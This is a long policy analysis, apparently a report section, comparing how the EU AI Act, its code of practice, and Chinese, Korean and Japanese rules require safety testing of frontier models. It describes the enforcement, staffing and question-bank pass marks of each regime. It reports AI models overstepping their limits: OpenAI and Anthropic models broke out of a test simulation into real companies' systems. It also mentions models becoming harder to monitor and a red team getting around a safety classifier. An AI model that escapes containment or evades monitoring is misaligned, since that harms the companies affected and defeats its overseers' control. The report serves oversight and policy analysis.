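Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The code sets out a sequence of steps that an imaginary model can illustrate.

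If a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and notifies the Commission on 15 March, it has four weeks, until 12 April, to adopt a safety framework that explains how it will carry out the later steps.

The company starts by identifying risks. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The company writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a small group with no laboratory training uses the model to grow a dangerous virus.

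Next, the company decides how much risk it will accept. The code calls for measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For biology, the company chooses three tiers: explaining textbook material, helping a trained biologist, and guiding a novice. It decides that a third-tier model is unacceptable without strong safeguards, and that a score of 70 percent on a set of laboratory planning tasks puts a model in that tier. The code also requires a safety margin, which the company sets at 10 points.

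In September the company tests the finished model with most of its safeguards removed, and the model scores 62 percent. This is below 70 but within the margin, so the company has to treat the model as if it had reached the third tier. The company adds a classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests, has a red team attack it, and re-estimates the remaining risk. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company has to take further measures, such as restricting the model or not releasing it.

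The code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, a company can skip these tests if it has already shown a comparable model to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise, it must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. In this case, the company hires a university team, which finds a way around the classifier, and the company repairs it.

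The first exception avoids wasting effort on repeating every outside test after a small update, and the second exists because few organisations have the expertise to do the work. But the company is the first to judge whether two models are similar, and the second exception could become routine while evaluators remain scarce.

The company sends the AI Office a model report by the launch on 1 November. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The office does not have to approve the report, so the launch goes ahead. The company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

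After the launch, the company must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Much of this work can count towards compliance elsewhere. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53.

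### Who signed the code

The Commission's list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

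The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign the code. Meta has to evaluate its models and report incidents, and it must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying. xAI must show the same for transparency and copyright. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials know less about how they work. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

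### Conformity assessment for high-risk uses

The Act's other testing regime covers AI systems with high-risk uses, regardless of the compute used to train them. These uses include selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and many tasks in policing, border control and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

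A company must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on European toys and electrical goods.

A company must complete the assessment before selling its system, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring, it does the assessment itself and needs no outside approval of the result. An independent organisation called a notified body may have to assess a biometric system if the company has not fully applied official standards. AI in a medical device goes through whatever outside examination the device already needs.

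### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 adds a duty for some of the organisations that use high-risk systems. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before using a system for the first time, they must describe:

- how they will use it, for how long and how often;
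- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

They must then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, and that organisations will have to use the final version.

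Under Article 27, before using a high-risk system to rank families for public housing, a European city would have to write down how the ranking might harm disabled applicants. It would not have to run a new test of error rates or get the authority's approval. The authority could use the written assessment later if the city ignored an obvious risk, and a rejected family could also rely on anti-discrimination law. The White House Blueprint recommended precautions similar to Article 27's, but it had no legal force.

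### The delays in the digital omnibus

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its technology rules. The European Commission had justified its proposal by citing practical difficulties that companies and others raised in consultations during 2025. One was that official technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
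|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
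| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The extra time benefits companies that make high-risk systems and the employers, banks and public bodies that use them. Frontier developers got no similar delay to their testing duties, though the original Act had already given providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

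People assessed by these systems have to wait another 16 months for protection, which many governments were not ready to provide anyway. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had named their main contact point for supervising AI by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. This poor preparation was a practical reason for delay, but the governments that gained time had caused part of the problem.

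### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to correct problems. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, so officials have to step in to stop a release.

The office can evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train for them.

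The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the company, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. By comparison, companies choose their own auditors under the American Joint Commitment, which does not define independence.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. The US Commerce Department needed no such finding when it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

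Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Prohibited uses of AI carry higher maximums, up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

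### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

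Officials soon became more forceful in public. After the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was time for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies had voluntarily given the office documents about the incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and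 what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers.

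### Whether the Act covers models inside a company

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers doubt that it covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because both companies' models were being tested at the time.

The Commission can reasonably argue that the Act's duties apply during development, at least for models that a company later releases. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, which would mean little if the duties never applied at that stage. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

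The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real companies' systems. But that clause was probably written for planned trials, not an accidental escape from a simulation.

The Commission has a weaker case if a company never releases the model. A developer could use such a model in its own research for months and might argue that it had never placed anything on the European market. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would close this gap by requiring government tests before internal deployment.

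The uncertainty also affects incident reports, because a reporting duty helps only if it applies to the models that caused the incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Under the code, signatories should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and there is no damage threshold like the one that kept the attack outside California's law.

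### Vague standards

Critics object that companies still make many of the most important decisions. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that officials could compare companies without requiring them all to use the same method.

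The code's rules on outside evaluators have the same weakness. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The paper also finds that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A company could claim to have had an independent evaluation after letting a team query its chatbot for a few days.

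The July regulation lists the kinds of access that officials can demand for their own evaluations. Defenders can make the usual argument that detailed rules soon go out of date, but the list shows that officials can be specific when they want to be. The Commission could use it as a model for the access that companies give outside evaluators.

### A small staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The news service Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, had a similar number of technical researchers two years earlier.

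The office has so few people that it has to rely heavily on what companies report. In an open letter described by Uuk, three policy groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and evaluation results. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

The Commission is hiring, and it can call on outside experts. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and launched a whistleblower tool that could help officials focus their limited time on real problems. But part-time advisers cannot replace staff who test models every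 day, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros will challenge any technical mistake.

### Cost and models withheld from Europe

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They argued that complex and unclear rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete.

In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical €170,000 high-risk system comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of about 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. The Commission wanted the law passed, and it made this forecast before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models. The cost would be a greater burden for a start-up than for a large company. For a frontier developer that already runs its own tests,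 the extra paperwork is probably a small part of the cost of a new model.

Losing access to new models would harm Europeans more. Meta and Apple both held back AI products from the EU in 2024, but neither case shows that a company kept a model out because of the AI Act's safety tests. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its dispute with regulators was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. Apple delayed several AI features and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

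## China, South Korea and Japan

A Chinese company must satisfy officials before it can offer a chatbot to the public, which neither the EU nor the United States requires. The officials mainly check what the chatbot says about politics and other sensitive subjects. South Korea's safety law for the largest models has been in force since January 2026 and carries very small fines. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties.

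### China's interim measures of 2023

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. They apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, regardless of training compute. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

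Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, promotes separatism or terrorism, or spreads false and harmful information. Companies must also take measures against discrimination and respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, these services include ordinary chatbots and image generators.

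If a provider breaks the measures, officials apply the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

The measures are agency rules, not a statute. China still had no national law specifically on AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

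### How filing works as a licence

Article 17 does not say that a company must wait for approval. It refers to an older filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to 10 working days after its service starts. But officials built a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. The pseudonymous author Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced it together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024:

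1. The company files its algorithm under the older procedure, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its own model and prepares a self-assessment report, a user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial internet office test accounts, so that officials can question the model before launch.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.
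5. Once officials are satisfied, they accept the filing and the service can open to the public.

Provincial offices pass the filings to the national regulator, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial officials also run their own tests. Some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call China's registration requirement a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

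Sheehan's description fits the evidence better. Euronews (2024) relayed a Financial Times report in which one company said its model had failed the first round of tests for unclear reasons. The company passed later, after guessing at what officials wanted. A company that only had to register would not have needed to guess. But the procedure was changing quickly in 2024, and the lawyers' accounts sometimes contradicted each other.

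No company formally fails, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but a company that keeps trying for a year loses a year of business.

### Filing numbers and waiting times

The number of generative AI services that had completed the national filing rose quickly:

| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
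| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first three figures come from *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), and the fourth from *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). The CAC published the last in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026).

The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October 2026. Three run on mobile phones, and one is designed to interact like a human companion. Another 955 apps and features had completed a simpler local registration by the end of October. This registration is for products that use a model already filed, such as a travel app that uses another company's chatbot. Each product must display the model's name and filing number.

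The CAC's figures count services rather than frontier models, and many of the models are probably small. The figures also omit unsuccessful applications. The Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the process. This was not a pass rate, because research institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

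Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial website, gives the best available estimate of the wait, three to six months. It estimates two to three months for the simpler registration. These figures are less reliable than the official counts, but they are consistent with the lawyers' descriptions of repeated testing. American companies that join the review under Order 14409 give officials up to 30 days.

Bit Wise suggested that, because of the wait, some companies might launch abroad while their filing was pending or sell to businesses instead of the public. In 2024 the CAC was reportedly struggling with the number of applications and considering whether to reserve the full procedure for riskier models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

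Most chatbot updates probably do not go through the whole procedure again. The CAC listed only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, and companies update their models much more often. The test standard does require companies to have a procedure for repeating their own assessment after an important update.

### The test standard and its 31 risks

A national committee on cybersecurity standards, SAC/TC260, wrote the first detailed instructions for the self-assessment. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, specified what companies were to test, how many questions to ask and what score to reach. Companies were to submit the results with their filing.

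The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which kept the main numbers and took effect on 1 November 2025. The organisations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some companies helped write the tests they are subject to.

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

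| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
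| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in areas such as medicine |

The tests therefore look mainly for political content, discrimination and illegality. Some of these risks would be familiar in any country. A European regulator, for example, might also object to a chatbot that defamed people or revealed their medical records. Testing for other risks protects the Chinese state from criticism. "Harm to the national image" could include an accurate answer about a famine or a massacre.

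### The question banks

Companies write the questions themselves. The main bank needs at least 2,000, covering every kind of output the service can produce and every language it supports. The company has to include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130

The company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month.

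Two smaller banks, with at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, covering the same 17 risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, culture, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The second bank prevents developers from making a chatbot politically safe simply by having it refuse every question about China, which would make it useless to a student revising for a history exam. The chatbot has to discuss sensitive subjects and still avoid prohibited answers. Euronews reported that China's most popular chatbots decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

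According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, officials required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum in the standard. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline.

The standard also covers training data. Before using a website or other source, a company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, staff must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

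### The pass marks worked through

The company draws random samples from its question banks and checks the model's answers:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Result needed on 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 | At least 90% | 900 or more acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 950 or more refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 50 or fewer refused |

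In the first test, an answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and the model passes if at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers and find false information in 40, discrimination in 30 and private information in 25. If no answer has more than one fault, 95 are bad and 905 are acceptable, so the model passes with 90.5 percent. The company must also check at least 1,000 answers with software, using keywords or a classifier, and reach 90 percent there too.

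A model that fails 10 percent of the test questions would give ordinary users bad answers far less often, because the questions are meant to provoke them. The test also applies to the model's direct output, before any separate filter removes bad answers, so the finished service should do better than the model.

But a model can have a high average score and still fail completely on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on separatism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5 percent. The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions has 20 on one risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 instead of refusing could still pass, because the limit is 15 answers.

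Officials can correct for this by questioning the model themselves, since neither standard limits what they may ask. A company that passes its own test by a wide margin could still have to retrain its model because of a few political answers.

The catalogue entry for *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classifies it as a recommended standard, but its numbers still matter because officials decide whether to accept a company's filing. The 90 percent mark is in the main text, while the marks for refusals appear only in an appendix of reference methods. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts whether the stricter provisions are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. A company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under the 2024 document, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had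 to sign an in-house report. The document also allowed a company to report that it had missed a requirement if it explained why and said how it would comply later.

### Catastrophic risks in Chinese standards and policy

The pass marks do not measure dangerous capabilities, so a company does not have to find out whether its model can break into a corporate network, help a novice grow a virus or evade its developer's control. Some of the 31 risks are related, since bomb-making instructions might count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But questions about separatism and defamation would not have revealed Kimi K3's ability to attack a simulated company network.

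A pass mark of 90 percent also suits everyday harms better than catastrophic ones. A provider whose service gives an offensive answer to one provocative question in ten can apologise and improve it. An attacker could get working instructions for a nerve agent by asking repeatedly, even if the model gave them only one time in ten.

The 2024 document mentioned catastrophic risks. It advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This advice came with no test or threshold, and the 2025 national standard left it out. The drafters may have wanted to limit the standard to risks that companies could already test for. The standard's introduction says it is mainly for services that can influence public opinion, and a model that designs toxins is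 dangerous for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

Catastrophic risks have received more attention in other policy documents. In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies published version 2.0 of a nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. In 2026 AI safety appeared in China's Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan sets the country's main domestic policies until 2030.

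The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, went further on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, as the National Business Daily reported in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026). He also promised:

- safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems;
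- regular reviews to change rules that no longer suit the technology;
- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision, with plans for containing any harm;
- pressure on developers to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

The second and third promises are partly meant to help companies. Wang also spoke of transition periods, lower compliance costs and agencies accepting each other's findings, so a company might not have to repeat the same test for several regulators.

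The phrase "whole life cycle" could be the most important part, because standards with that scope could cover training, internal use and the tests themselves. The 2023 measures apply only once a company offers a service to the public, so they would not cover an accident before release, like the Hugging Face attack. Incident reports would also give officials information that a question bank can't provide.

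According to *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (新浪财经, 2026), Wang said that several AI safety incidents around the world that year were a reason for concern. He also said that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international emergency. He called for countries to develop safety standards together and warn each other about vulnerabilities.

These are statements of intent. Wang's reported remarks included no draft law, date or capability threshold, and no statement that the government would test models for catastrophic risks. China could add such tests more easily than most countries, because officials already get access to public chatbots before launch and can delay their release. But testers who are good at spotting forbidden political content may know little about virology or software exploits. To stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights abroad, the filing procedure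 would also need to cover more than public services in China.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry, including data centres and start-ups, and imposes duties on AI companies.

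The safety duties in Article 32 apply above a training compute threshold. The government set it by decree at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53. The decree's other criteria are whether a model uses the most advanced technology and whether it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, said that no existing model met all the criteria.

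A company with a covered model must:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle;
2. set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
3. submit the results to the ministry.

The company does the assessment itself, and the act sets no passing score. The ministry can learn about a danger before the public does, but the company does not need the ministry's approval to release the model. The act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea to deal with the ministry.

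Separate rules cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, regardless of compute. Companies that provide it must have a risk management plan, human oversight and ways to protect users, and must keep records of these measures. Under the act, they need only make an effort to assess the effects on basic rights, whereas the EU will require some organisations to complete such an assessment.

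The law sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for not telling users that a product uses certain kinds of AI, not appointing a local representative when the law requires one, or disobeying an order from the ministry. Neglecting the safety duties does not lead directly to a fine. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and never assessed it, the ministry would first have to investigate and order the company to comply, and could fine it only if it ignored the order.

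For a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, a $20,000 fine is 0.001 percent of that revenue, and a single week of expert red-teaming could cost more. The fine alone gives such a company little reason to comply. The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation may matter more, because a large company is unlikely to openly defy the government of a country where it wants to do business.

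The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies should not face any before late January 2027. The delay gives them time to understand the new law, and start-ups need that time more than frontier developers do. But it also means the ministry's willingness to enforce the act is still untested.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and the act was fully in force by September. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to adopt a national AI plan.

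The act has no compute threshold and does not require any company to test a model. Companies that develop AI or use it in their business must cooperate with government policy, but they face no penalty under the act for refusing. Under Article 16, the government investigates cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. For example, if a chatbot helped criminals defraud pensioners, officials could study how it happened and advise the developer to add safeguards. The developer could decline, but it would risk bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law.

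Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, provides technical advice. It publishes guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, but companies are not required to follow them.

Japan's government avoided penalties for several reasons. The country was behind others in developing and using AI, and officials feared that strict rules would discourage investment. They also argued that existing laws covered many harms, since fraud and copyright infringement are illegal with or without AI. Guidelines are also easier to update than a statute when the technology changes. But surveys showed that many Japanese people were worried about AI, so the government wanted a law that would let it investigate problems.

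The argument about existing laws is strongest for ordinary crimes, where police can identify an offender and a court can compensate the victim, and weaker for catastrophic risks, where punishment comes too late. Japan can also rely to some extent on testing in other countries, because a developer that has tested a model to comply with the EU's AI Act will usually offer the same model in Japan. This testing costs Japan nothing, but it gives Japanese officials no right to see the results and would not cover a powerful model that a Japanese company developed only for its home market.

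### Compulsion in the three countries

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that avoids every forbidden political subject but can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. In China, the company could pass the standard tests and complete its filing unless an official happened to ask the model about viruses. If one did, the CAC could keep the service closed indefinitely. In South Korea, if the model met the decree's other conditions, the company would have to look for the danger, reduce it and report to the ministry, but could launch without permission. In Japan, officials could investigate and offer advice.

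China's de facto licence is by far the strongest of the three, but it mainly targets speech. South Korea's light statute covers a wider range of dangers but carries almost no financial penalty. Whether a government will find a catastrophic risk therefore depends on what the testers look for and has little to do with its power to stop a release.

China's system also supports the James Madison Institute's warning that officials who can block a release may make political demands. The Chinese rules are openly intended to control model output, and officials can raise objections that the published standards don't cover.

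Japan's approach avoids this danger because officials have almost nothing to withhold. It works as long as companies want to cooperate, and most large developers have reasons to, including protecting their reputation and winning government business. But a company under pressure to release a model before its rivals is the most likely to ignore advice, and the act gives officials no power to delay the release.
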